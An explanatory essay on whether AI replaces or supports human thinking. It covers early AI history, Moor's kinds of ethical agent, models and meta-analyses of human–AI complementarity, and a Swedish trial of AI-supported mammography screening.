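# Does AI replace or support human information processing, and can ethics be computed?

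## What does it mean for AI to replace or support human information processing?

Artificial intelligence (AI) can do a piece of mental work in a person's place, or it can help a person who still does the work. Researchers have held both views of AI since the 1950s. The difference affects how much ethics a machine needs, because a machine that makes decisions alone may need some way to tell good decisions from bad ones, whereas a person who only takes information from a machine can supply that judgment. This raises an older question in philosophy and computer science about whether a computer can work out ethical answers at all.

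A patient who has had a cough for six weeks might go to any of three clinics for a chest X-ray. In the first, a doctor reads the image alone, notices a pale patch in the left lung, and compares it with last year's image. The doctor thinks a scar is more likely than a tumour but orders a more detailed scan to be safe. In the second, software has already marked the patch and estimated a 12 per cent chance of cancer, and the doctor considers both the image and the estimate before ordering the scan. In the third, software makes the same estimate and books the scan without a doctor, because the clinic has set a threshold of 10 per cent. The patient gets the same scan in each case, but the doctor does all of the work in the first clinic, some of it in the second and none in the third.

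### The steps of the work

Psychologists describe this kind of work as information processing. Crump Lab's *Information Processing* quotes Ulric Neisser's 1967 definition of cognition as all the processes that transform, reduce, elaborate, store, recover and use sensory input. Here, information processing covers taking in information, analysing it, using it to make a choice and acting on that choice, whether a person or a machine does this.

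Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed that division into four in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, to provide an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. Their stages are acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. For the patient with the cough, acquisition means capturing the image and finding last year's. Analysis produces the estimate that the patch is probably a scar. Selection means choosing a scan over waiting, and carrying out that decision means booking the appointment. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, so a single system may do nearly all of the analysis and none of the selection, roughly as in the second clinic.

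A substitute is a system that performs a step of information processing in a person's place, while an aid changes or improves a step that a person still performs. Engineers usually define automation in a way that is close to this definition of a substitute. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in *Automation* (2003), defined it as a device or system that independently accomplishes a function that a human formerly carried out. The word "formerly" makes that definition a little too narrow here. If a clinic that never had anyone to read its X-rays installs software to read them, the software is a substitute even though nobody gave up the task.

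"Replace" and "support" both describe what a machine does at particular steps, and one machine can do both. The box-drawing software in the second clinic replaces the doctor's first search of the image and supports the doctor's choice, which raises some doubt about how fundamental the distinction is.

### The machine in the person's place

A computer was once a clerk who did calculations by hand. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) explains the digital computer as a machine meant to carry out any operation that such a clerk could do. The clerk follows fixed rules from a book, may not depart from them, and has as much paper as the work requires. In the machine that replaces the clerk, a store takes over from the paper and the rule book, an executive unit does the individual calculations, and a control makes sure that the machine follows its instructions correctly and in the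 right order.

Turing's test also works by substitution. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, and Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. He expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. He also hoped that machines would eventually "compete with men in all purely intellectual fields". The people in the game compete with the machine or judge it, and none of them uses it to think better.

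Five years later, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) named the new field in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted ten men to spend two months of the summer of 1956 studying the conjecture that one can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. One of their aims was to have machines "solve kinds of problems now reserved for humans". Their list of topics did not include ethics, but if moral judgment is a feature of intelligence, the conjecture implies that somebody could in principle describe it well enough to program it.

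The boldest of these early statements came from the economist Herbert Simon and the computer scientist Allen Newell. Simon gave it as an after-dinner address to operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, and it was published as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. The economics blog Conversable Economist reproduces long passages in *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). Simon and Newell called problems well-structured if people can state them explicitly in numbers and solve them by known and feasible methods. Most executive decisions, they said, are not like this. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy works with words rather than numbers, and anyone judging the quality of a school system has only a vague goal to judge it by. They added that no suitable algorithm exists for most practical problems. Managers handled these ill-structured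 problems by judgment and intuition.

Simon and Newell thought computers could now handle them too, using heuristics, rules of thumb that guide a search without guaranteeing success. Their main evidence was a program they had built with J. C. Shaw that discovered proofs of mathematical theorems. They admitted that there were still very few successful examples, but they forecast that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs, or of statements about programs, by then.

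The chess forecast came true in 1997, thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. In an email exchange the following year (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again in the same position. The dates were badly wrong, at least for chess, but the delay is not evidence that a person has to do the work. The lecture's account of ill-structured problems is more useful for ethics than its forecasts. A hard ethical decision usually depends on words more than numbers, has a goal that people struggle to state, and has no agreed method of solution. Simon and Newell thought machines were about to take on problems of this sort.

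### The machine as partner

The other picture, in which AI supports human thinking, has a less clear-cut origin. William Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), wrote about amplifying intelligence in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He argued that solving a problem is largely a matter of selecting the right item from a set of possible ones. Intelligence tests mostly measure how well people do this, he reasoned, so intellectual power may simply be the power of appropriate selection. Since engineers can amplify a power of selection, Ashby concluded that they can amplify intellectual power much as they amplify physical power.

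Ashby introduced the idea of amplification, but others made the person essential to it. His own illustrations don't require a person using the amplifier. He imagined a talking black box that kept giving correct answers to difficult problems, and he pointed to genes, which build a brain better than any they could have specified in detail. Either example could equally illustrate a substitute for a person.

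J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist, based his case for human-computer partnership partly on a small study of himself. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he did during the hours he thought of as work. Licklider (1960) reported in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs, or teaching an assistant to plot them, and saw the relationship immediately once he had a graph. He once needed to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech against background noise. No two of the experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, so he calculated for several hours to make the figures comparable, then needed a few seconds to learn what he wanted to know. He was also somewhat embarrassed to notice that he often chose what to work on according to how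 much clerical labour it would take.

This is one man's record of a few months, and Licklider acknowledged that the sample was inadequate, but his inference was modest enough to hold despite that. He inferred that machines could search, calculate and plot better than people, and that a person with such a machine close at hand would think better. In the partnership he imagined, people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also deal with rare events that nobody had programmed for. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data and do the routine work between decisions. In terms of the four stages, the machine would do much of the acquiring and analysing, and people would do most of the selecting.

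Licklider allowed the computer some diagnosis and pattern-matching, but only in "a clearly secondary status". Reading an X-ray is largely pattern-matching, so the software in the second clinic already does work that he expected to remain mainly human.

Licklider called the arrangement symbiosis, after pairs of species that depend on each other, such as the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. He distinguished it from systems that include people without mainly supporting them. In some large military and industrial systems of the 1950s, engineers had aimed for full automation, fallen short, and left human operators to do whatever could not be automated. Licklider called these systems semi-automatic rather than symbiotic, because the operators were there more to help the machine than to be helped by it.

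Licklider also did not think the partnership would last. He conceded to AI enthusiasts that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines could not do much militarily significant thinking alone before 1980. Writing in March 1960, Licklider reckoned that this left about five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He expected those years to be the most creative in history. The best-known early argument for using computers to support human thinking was therefore an argument for a temporary arrangement, and Licklider disagreed with Simon and Newell chiefly about timing.

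Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, defined the aid more fully and set no such end date. His *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report for the US Air Force's research office, defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it as far as that person needs to, and find solutions. He counted faster understanding as a gain, along with partial understanding of situations that had been too complex to grasp before. He had in mind the problems of diplomats, executives, lawyers and scientists, some lasting twenty minutes and others twenty years. He wanted a whole way of working that combined hunches and a human feel for a situation with powerful electronic tools. Engelbart's standard for the machine was therefore what it enabled a person to do, whereas Turing and Simon had judged it by its own performance.

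### Ethical machines and computable questions

A cash machine that hands over the right amount of money behaves acceptably without any notion of honesty. A bank clerk who hands over the right amount may do so because stealing is wrong. The philosopher James Moor described this as the difference between acting according to ethics and acting from it. In 2006 he placed machines on a scale of four kinds of ethical agent, which he restated in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007) and, for general readers, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009).

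An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch is one if it gets its owner to appointments on time. Moor also cites the robot camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the demand for child riders. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually about safety, built into its design. Examples include cash machines and devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground.

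An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information in a variety of situations, process it, and work out a reasonable answer when principles conflict. The robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws before they act, are fictional examples. Moor suggested that a real one might be a robot that distributes help after a disaster like Hurricane Katrina and has to decide whom to help first. A full ethical agent makes judgments of this kind and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality, meaning mental states that are about something. Normal adult humans are the standard example. Moor thought researchers should aim for more than implicit ethical agents, but that full ones were too ambitious a goal for the time being. Czyszczoń (2025) has reassessed the value of Moor's scale for regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

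The software in the third clinic is an implicit ethical agent. Somebody weighed missed cancers against needless scans and settled on 10 per cent, and the program applies that figure without weighing anything itself. An explicit ethical agent would consider what a scan would mean for this patient, who might be frail or might have asked for no further tests. Moor allowed that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree. This is plausible, since a developer could keep adding rules, such as one for frail patients and another for those who have refused tests.

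Whether a machine could do such weighing depends partly on whether the problem is computable. An algorithm is a finite list of instructions that can be followed step by step without further insight, as Turing's clerk follows the rule book. A question is computable if some algorithm always finishes with the right answer, whatever case it is given. For example, whether one whole number divides another exactly is computable, and children learn a method for it at school. The definition does not depend on speed. Nor does it depend on the type of computer, because, as Turing explained, a single digital computer with enough storage and a suitable program can do the work of any other. In ethics, "computable" can mean different things, depending on what counts as a case and as a right answer. Machines can also do some tasks well even though no algorithm of this kind exists for them. Moor observed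 that people act ethically without one, and he saw no reason why a robot could not use whatever procedure they use.

In the clinic, both questions arise at the stage of selecting a decision. A scan costs money, exposes the patient to radiation and may cause weeks of worry, while waiting could give a tumour time to grow. Choosing between scanning and waiting is partly a medical matter and partly an ethical one, and a doctor who chooses deals with both parts. If software chooses, either the developers and the clinic settle the ethical part in advance by fixing a threshold, or the software works it out for each patient. Only the second approach requires an explicit ethical agent and a procedure for weighing the possible harms. Even when software only assists and the doctor chooses, ethical decisions made in advance affect the choice, because somebody decided that the screen should show a box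 and a 12 per cent chance of cancer but not the chance of harm from the scan.

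## Is there a real difference between replacing and supporting?

We could truthfully call the software in the second clinic, like many other tools, either a substitute or an aid. If the choice between the two words is only a habit of speech, we can't use it to decide how much ethics a machine needs.

### Levels of description

When an accountant adds up a column of figures with a calculator, the calculator does the adding in the accountant's place and also supports the accountant, who needs the total to finish a client's tax return. Nearly every aid or substitute likewise replaces a person in a smaller task while supporting someone in a larger one. Even the software in the third clinic, which books scans with no doctor involved, supports a manager who is trying to shorten the waiting list.

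So whether AI replaces or supports people has no answer until somebody names a task. The answer is then not arbitrary, just as it is a fact that a shop is north of the station even if it is also south of the river. For the task of adding, a calculator replaces the accountant, because the calculator does the adding however we describe the work.

The objection is stronger against sweeping claims. A company that says its product "supports doctors" can nearly always find a level of description at which this is true. The level that matters for ethics is the one at which somebody chooses between options that are better or worse for people. In the clinics, that choice is whether to scan or to wait.

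### What a tool does to the task

Another objection concerns the word "support", which suggests that a tool makes a person better at something. Giardino (2025), in *Cognitive Artifacts*, traces the term "cognitive artefact" to the American cognitive scientist Donald Norman, who used it in 1991 for devices that maintain, display or operate on information to represent something, as a map represents a city. Norman argued that, from the user's point of view, a tool changes the task. A shopper with a list has the same memory as before, but now has to write the list, remember to bring it and read it in the shop. An observer may still conclude that the list has amplified the shopper's ability, because the shopper can do more with it than without it.

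Hutchins (1999) made this point about calculators in an earlier encyclopaedia entry with the same title as Giardino's. A calculator seems to amplify a person's arithmetic if we look only at the answers, but the person uses different skills to get them.

The way a problem is presented can greatly change the work a person has to do. Norman, in *Things that make us smart* (1993), describes a game in which two players take turns picking digits from 1 to 9, using each digit only once. The first to hold three digits that add up to 15 wins. If one player has 8, 4 and 5, and the other, who moves next, has 2 and 3, the second player has to work out that 4 and 5 need only a 6, and take the 6 first. The digits can also be written in a square, with 4, 3, 8 in the top row, 9, 5, 1 in the middle and 2, 7, 6 at the bottom. Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, so the game becomes noughts and crosses.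 The second player can then see the threat along the diagonal without doing any arithmetic, even though they are no better at arithmetic than before.

Norman also reports work by the psychologist Ruth Day on the prescription of an 81-year-old man who had had a mild stroke. The doctor's list gave six medicines, each with its own schedule, and the man had trouble remembering which pills to take. Day rearranged the list as a grid of medicines against times of day, and people interpreted the grid more accurately than the list. The person who draws up such a grid does some of the patient's working-out in advance.

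If Norman is right, an aid always changes a person's job somewhat, so what matters is what the new job is. The doctor in the first clinic asks what the pale patch is, while the doctor in the second also has to decide whether to believe an estimate of 12 per cent. Tankelevitch, Kittur and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of system in *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI*, a synthesis of a workshop held in Yokohama. Some systems help people with difficulties along the way so that they can solve a task themselves, reasoning forward to an answer. Others produce an answer and leave people to reason backward from it. Vendors could sell both as support, but the second kind may leave a person with little to do except approve the answer.

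### Tools as parts of a mind

The distinction between replacing and supporting assumes that the person and the machine are separate. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers questioned that boundary in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there. Inga, who has an ordinary memory, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto believed the museum was at that address before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she thought about it. If they are right, the notebook is part of Otto's mind, and it is a mistake to describe it as a support for his mind.

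Clark and Chalmers thought only some tools qualify. Otto's notebook does because he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, can easily get at its contents, and trusts them automatically. He also consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, which is why it is there. They were less sure this last condition was necessary.

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa objected that a tool can be causally coupled to a person's thinking without being part of it. Robert Rupert pointed out that human memory has peculiarities a notebook lacks, such as old associations interfering with new ones, so a science that treats the two as one kind of thing may learn little. As Giardino explains it, Hutchins's view is that thinking can be spread across internal and external structures, but a shopping list still doesn't change anybody's memory. *Distributed Cognition* (2000) gives the example of an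 airline cockpit, where remembering involves the pilots' own memories, the objects they handle and what they pass to one another.

The conditions fit a notebook better than most AI. A chatbot's answer to a new question contains claims the user has never accepted before. The doctor who weighs the software's estimate doesn't trust it automatically. A doctor who did would come closer to meeting the conditions but would be using the software worse. A tool can therefore be part of someone's mind without being good for it. Clark returned to the subject in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), arguing that building hybrid thinking systems is basic to human nature and that people now need to get better at judging what to trust.

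Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, go further and treat AI as part of the self, so that safety depends on how the person and the AI regulate each other. Yet they still leave goals, the interpretation of context and decisions that involve values to people, and pattern recognition and fast inference to the AI. They see the danger in unstructured delegation, especially when AI takes over evaluation and no new practices preserve the person's judgment. This warning makes sense only if we can tell which steps the person does and which the AI does. Even if Otto's notebook is part of his mind, we can still ask what he could do without it.

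### Replacement, enhancement and displacement

In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, Olivia Guest (2025), a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, defines AI as any relationship in which people hand some human cognitive labour, however little, to a machine or an algorithm. This is far wider than ordinary usage. An abacus can count as AI, and so can an alarm clock, which does the work of the "knocker-uppers" who once woke dockers in London. Such a wide definition helps us compare new cases with old and familiar ones.

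Guest then asks what kind of relationship it is. There are three kinds, which can overlap, and each has typical properties.

| Guest's criterion | Replacement | Enhancement | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Neutral | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Effect on the person's thinking | None | New skills | Lost skills |
| Hidden human labour | Minimal | Possible | Maximal |
| Equivalence to a human | Worse or the same | Different | None |
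| Human in the loop | Rare | Possible | Common |
| What the person puts in | Transparent | Transparent | Opaque |
| Desired output | Specified | Formal | Unspecified |

The abacus is a case of enhancement, because it does nothing without a skilled user and people who learn it get better at mental arithmetic. The digital computer displaced human computers, who in the twentieth century were often women. Katherine Johnson, who calculated spacecraft trajectories by hand at NASA, recalled that when her colleagues began using electronic computers, they asked her to check the machine's result. Guest objects that such people and machines were never equivalent, because a person who calculates where a shell will land can also ask whether anyone should fire it.

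The calculator falls between these cases. A child who can read numbers and press buttons but hasn't learned to add can get the right answer without learning how. Guest calls this displacement and says it is why schools keep calculators from children who lack basic numeracy. An adult who can already add saves time and loses almost no skill, except perhaps at long division. Guest describes the adult's use as probably enhancement in one place and as neutral replacement in another. The choice depends on whether saving time counts as a benefit when the person gains no new skill. The child and the adult use the same machine, so the difference in its effect comes from what each could already do.

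Guest uses both "replacement" and "displacement" for cases where a machine performs a step in a person's place. The distinction is helpful because displacement erodes the person's abilities, while replacement leaves them intact. But classifying a use as displacement requires first deciding that it does harm, so the classification can't then serve as evidence of harm.

Guest also uses the label "displacement" for large language models in essay writing, image generators in art and chatbots in companionship, and calls the relationship harmful and deskilling in every case. Guest's reasons include the hidden work of badly paid people who refine the systems, and the difficulty of knowing whether the output is what the user wanted. Those complaints may hold for every user, but loss of skill is harder to generalise about. A student who has never written an essay and a historian who has written two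 hundred have different relationships to the same language model, much as the child and the adult do to the calculator.

### One person's substitute, another person's aid

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb similarly argued in *Do We Want Less Automation?* (2023) that automating a task for one person can augment another. For example, navigation software replaces the skill of a taxi driver who spent years memorising a city's streets, while making the job possible for a newcomer who can drive but doesn't know the city.

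The same AI tool can support one person and replace another. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations at least partly succeeded 89 per cent of the time, and everyone else 88 per cent. On a stricter measure, which required verifiable evidence such as passing tests, the figures were 34 and 29 per cent. A model judged success from the transcripts, so the figures don't show how much of the code people went on to use. Still, a lawyer can apparently now use the agent to build a script that flags missing clauses in a folder of contracts, which the firm might otherwise have paid a programmer to write.

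That programmer may be hard to identify. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, where people described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Much of the replacement may therefore affect people who were never hired.

### Counting automated and augmented use

Anthropic also tries to measure the two kinds of use directly in its Economic Index, by sorting conversations with Claude into five types of interaction. It counts two of them as automation. In directive use, a person hands over a whole task ("translate this document"). In feedback loops, the person asks for an edit and then a change to it. The other three types, task iteration, validation and learning, count as augmentation.

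Conversations on Claude.ai, the version for the general public, are split almost evenly between augmentation and automation. In its January report, Anthropic (2026) classed 52 per cent of conversations from November 2025 as augmented and 45 per cent as automated, whereas automation had been more common in the previous report. By February 2026 the augmented share was 53 per cent, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Automation is much more common where developers build Claude into their own software. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were more likely to iterate and less likely to hand over whole tasks than newer users, although the company had earlier guessed the opposite.

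The newest report, from June, gives no overall split, but it shows how much the balance depends on the product. Anthropic (2026) compared similar requests for blog posts and articles in chat or its work agent Cowork with those in Claude Code. The median conversation took 13 rounds in chat and Cowork, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt. The AI had more autonomy in Claude Code for 26 of the 31 kinds of output compared, and on average a gap in autonomy remained when the comparison was limited to conversations on the same model.

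A single label for a whole conversation leaves out how the work was divided. Anthropic found that in the typical Claude Code session, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but about 20 per cent of the decisions about how to carry them out, so either label would describe half of the session badly. The coding also counts "make it more casual" as automation, although the person who types it has read a draft and judged it. It doesn't record whether the user could have done the task alone or what happens after the chat ends. For example, a professional translator who checks every line and a tourist who can't read a word may both type "translate this document". The figures describe styles of conversation fairly well, but they are weak evidence of how much human thinking AI has replaced.

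### A test for particular uses

There is still a real difference between replacing and supporting, but it applies to uses of a machine and depends on the task, the person and the time. To classify a use, one can ask who could still do the task without the machine, who checks the result, and whose judgment is final.

The accountant could do the sum herself, would notice an absurd total and decides what goes on the tax return, so the calculator has replaced some adding and nothing else important. The child can't do the sum or check it, and accepts whatever the display shows. Johnson could check the computer's trajectory because she could calculate one herself. If NASA had kept the computer but lost everyone with her skill, people would have relied on the same machine without being able to check its results.

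In the second clinic, a doctor who can read X-rays compares the estimate with the image and decides. In the third, many doctors could still read the image, but none checks it before the software books the scan. Whoever chose the 10 per cent threshold made the deciding judgment, perhaps years earlier and without this patient in mind.

The answers sometimes conflict. The lawyer with the script can check whether it flags the right clauses but can't check the code, so the agent is an aid in reviewing contracts and a substitute in programming. At Anthropic, the problem is the volume of output. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so employees build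 tools to monitor the agents. They may be able to do the work themselves and free to reject any of it, but the agent is still a substitute in whatever work nobody reads, even if it is officially an assistant.

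## When does a person with AI do better than either alone?

Complementarity means that a person with AI does better than either the person or the AI alone. This is a stricter standard than helping the person, and many systems that help people fail to meet it. For example, a doctor who reads X-rays with software might find more tumours than the doctor would alone but fewer than the software would alone. The clinic would then find the most tumours by using the software without the doctor.

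### New information and the use people make of it

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, built a mathematical model of when to expect complementarity. Its main result is that the improvement a person gets from AI equals the value the AI's new information would have if the person used it perfectly, minus the harm from using it imperfectly. This holds exactly for squared error and several other common ways of scoring mistakes. If the harm exceeds the value, the person would do better without the AI, however accurate it is.

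How much new information an AI provides depends on what the person already has. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each flag 70 per cent of the people who have it and 1 per cent of those who don't. After a flag from either one, the chance that the patient is ill is only 6.5 per cent, because healthy people are so much more common. If both flag the patient and they relied on different evidence, the chance rises to 83.1 per cent. But if the AI reacted to the same shadow on the same image in the same way as the doctor, its flag adds no information. The chance is then still 6.5 per cent, though a doctor who takes the agreement as independent confirmation will believe it is 83.1 per cent.

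Economists call this mistake correlation neglect, which means treating pieces of evidence as independent when they partly come from the same source. They have observed it in experiments on belief formation and financial decisions, and Amin and colleagues assume that people make the same mistake with AI.

The model applies this to estimating a quantity, such as the width of a tumour. The precision of a piece of information is one divided by the variance of its error, so more precise information has smaller errors. Let *p* be the precision of what anyone would know before examining the patient, *h* the precision of the person's own information and *a* the precision of the AI's. The overlap, *s*, is the share of the AI's information that the person already has. Loss is the average squared error of the final estimate, so lower is better. The three losses are:

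- person alone: 1/(*p* + *h*)
- AI alone: 1/(*p* + *a*)
- person with AI: 1/(*p* + *h* + *a*) + 2*sa*/(*p* + *h* + *a*)²

In the last formula, the first term is the loss the person would have if the two sources really were independent. The second is a penalty for overlap, which disappears when *s* is zero. The person in this model knows exactly how reliable they and the AI are, and their only mistake is to count shared evidence twice.

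Comparing the formulas gives two thresholds. The AI starts to improve on the person alone, which Amin and colleagues call augmentation, once *a* exceeds (*p* + *h*)(2*s* − 1). If the overlap is less than a half this number is negative, so even a very weak AI helps. The AI alone then overtakes the person with AI once *a* exceeds

[*h* − 2*sp* + √((*h* − 2*sp*)² + 8*sh*(*p* + *h*))] / 4*s*.

A person with AI does better than either alone between the two thresholds. If the overlap is above 1/2 + *h*/(2(*p* + *h*)), there is no such range, and the person or the AI, whichever is more precise, should work alone.

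### A worked example

Suppose the prior information and the person's information both have a precision of 1, and the person already has 60 per cent of the AI's information. The threshold is then 0.4 for augmentation and about 1.21 for automation. The losses at three levels of AI precision are as follows.

| AI precision | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, counting shared evidence twice | Person with AI, using it ideally |
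|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

At 0.2, AI assistance slightly increases the person's loss. Perfect use of the AI's new information would reduce the loss by about 0.0085, but counting the rest of its information twice adds about 0.0126. At 1, the person and the AI are equally good and do better together than either does alone. At 1.5, the AI still helps the person, but the person makes the AI's answer worse, so the AI should work alone.

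The last column changes that conclusion, because with ideal use, the person with AI beats the AI alone in every row. The AI alone wins in practice only because people misuse its advice. At worst, an ideal user would tie with the AI, and only if the AI already had everything the user knew.

Presenting the advice differently can bring a further gain. At an AI precision of 1, 40 per cent of the AI's information is new to the person, and it would provide a precision of 0.4 if the person could see it separately. But the AI in this model gives only one estimate, which mixes the old and new evidence, and even an ideal user can extract a precision of just 0.25 from it. A screen that showed the doctor the evidence only the software had considered could therefore be more useful than a single figure of 12 per cent. Amin and colleagues similarly recommend training AI to predict what people miss.

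They also conclude that automation is unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people get no better at using it. They argue that overlap depends mostly on the field, because an AI that takes in more from the same sources will pick up new and familiar material in roughly constant proportions. The AI's precision can then rise past the threshold while the overlap stays about the same.

Their formulas, when rearranged, support a somewhat weaker claim, that the AI alone can beat the person with AI only if it has more than half of the information the person has. In the example, the threshold is about 73 per cent. Software that reads X-rays may well have that much of the information a radiologist uses. An AI that advises a family doctor may never reach that share if most of what the doctor knows about a patient comes from twenty years of conversation and was never recorded.

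### What experiments found

Most experiments on people with AI come from before the current generation of models. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to report how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. They measured the differences with Hedges' g, which expresses a gap between two groups in standard deviations.

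People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone, by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If performance was all that mattered, it would have been better on average to use whichever of the two did better alone.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. One team tested several tasks using the same interface and an equally accurate AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people with the AI 90 per cent.

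Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They didn't test this, but it is a plausible explanation for the bird result. The explanation in Amin's model is different, though both mechanisms could operate at once. In that model, people know how reliable both sources are and make mistakes only in how they handle the evidence the sources share.

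The kind of task also made a statistically significant difference. In decisions between fixed options, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27. In creating something open-ended, such as a text or an image, it did better by 0.19, though this estimate rests on only 34 effect sizes and its interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48.

In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, as in the second clinic. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average effect was 0.22, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could easily be zero. The disappointing average therefore mostly reflects one way of working, in which the AI and the person each do the whole task and the person picks the answer.

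The AI in these experiments was far weaker than today's, so the figures are out of date, but the pattern may matter more now. As AI improves, it outperforms people at more tasks, and those are the tasks where adding a person made results worse. An early example with a language model is a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez (2026) discusses in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Fifty doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, a model from 2023, had a median score of 76 per cent and those without it scored 74, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92.

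### Whether people can learn to use AI

A person who never finds out whether the AI was right has little chance of learning when to trust it. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies behind the meta-analysis and found that only 10 had conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice.

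With that feedback, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (0.12, with a 95 per cent credible interval from −0.28 to 0.34). Without it, they did slightly worse (−0.17, from −0.37 to 0.00). The estimated difference between the two conditions was 0.34, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.69.

The contrast was sharper where the AI also explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, the estimate was clearly negative, at −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11). With both, it was 0.30, but the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48 and the estimate is based on only 24 effect sizes. Without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. Berger and colleagues infer that an explanation helps only people who can find out whether it was good. Otherwise, it may make a wrong answer more persuasive.

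That hypothesis is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways. When Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis, adding each of the original study's other factors in turn, the direction of the effect stayed the same, but factors nobody recorded could still explain it.

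Feedback is also easier to provide in a laboratory than in most jobs. A participant who classifies birds can see the right answer a second later. The doctor in the second clinic who decides against a scan may not find out for a year whether that decision was right, and may never find out if the patient moves away.

### Two readers, one reader and a machine

The best evidence from everyday work comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard double reading or screening with AI. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read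 those scored 10. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, reports that about 90 per cent of these examinations went to a single reader.

For those examinations, the AI replaced the second radiologist and assisted the first, and a radiologist still read every image.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per thousand women screened, compared with 5.0 in the standard group. They also did 44.2 per cent fewer readings (61,248 compared with 109,692), and the rate of false alarms was almost the same.

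A higher detection rate is less impressive if just as many cancers turn up later. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted the cancers diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per thousand women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial therefore showed that screening with AI was not meaningfully worse on this measure, but did not show that it was better. Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that were caught at screening, was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without. In both groups, 98.5 per cent of women without cancer were correctly given the all-clear.

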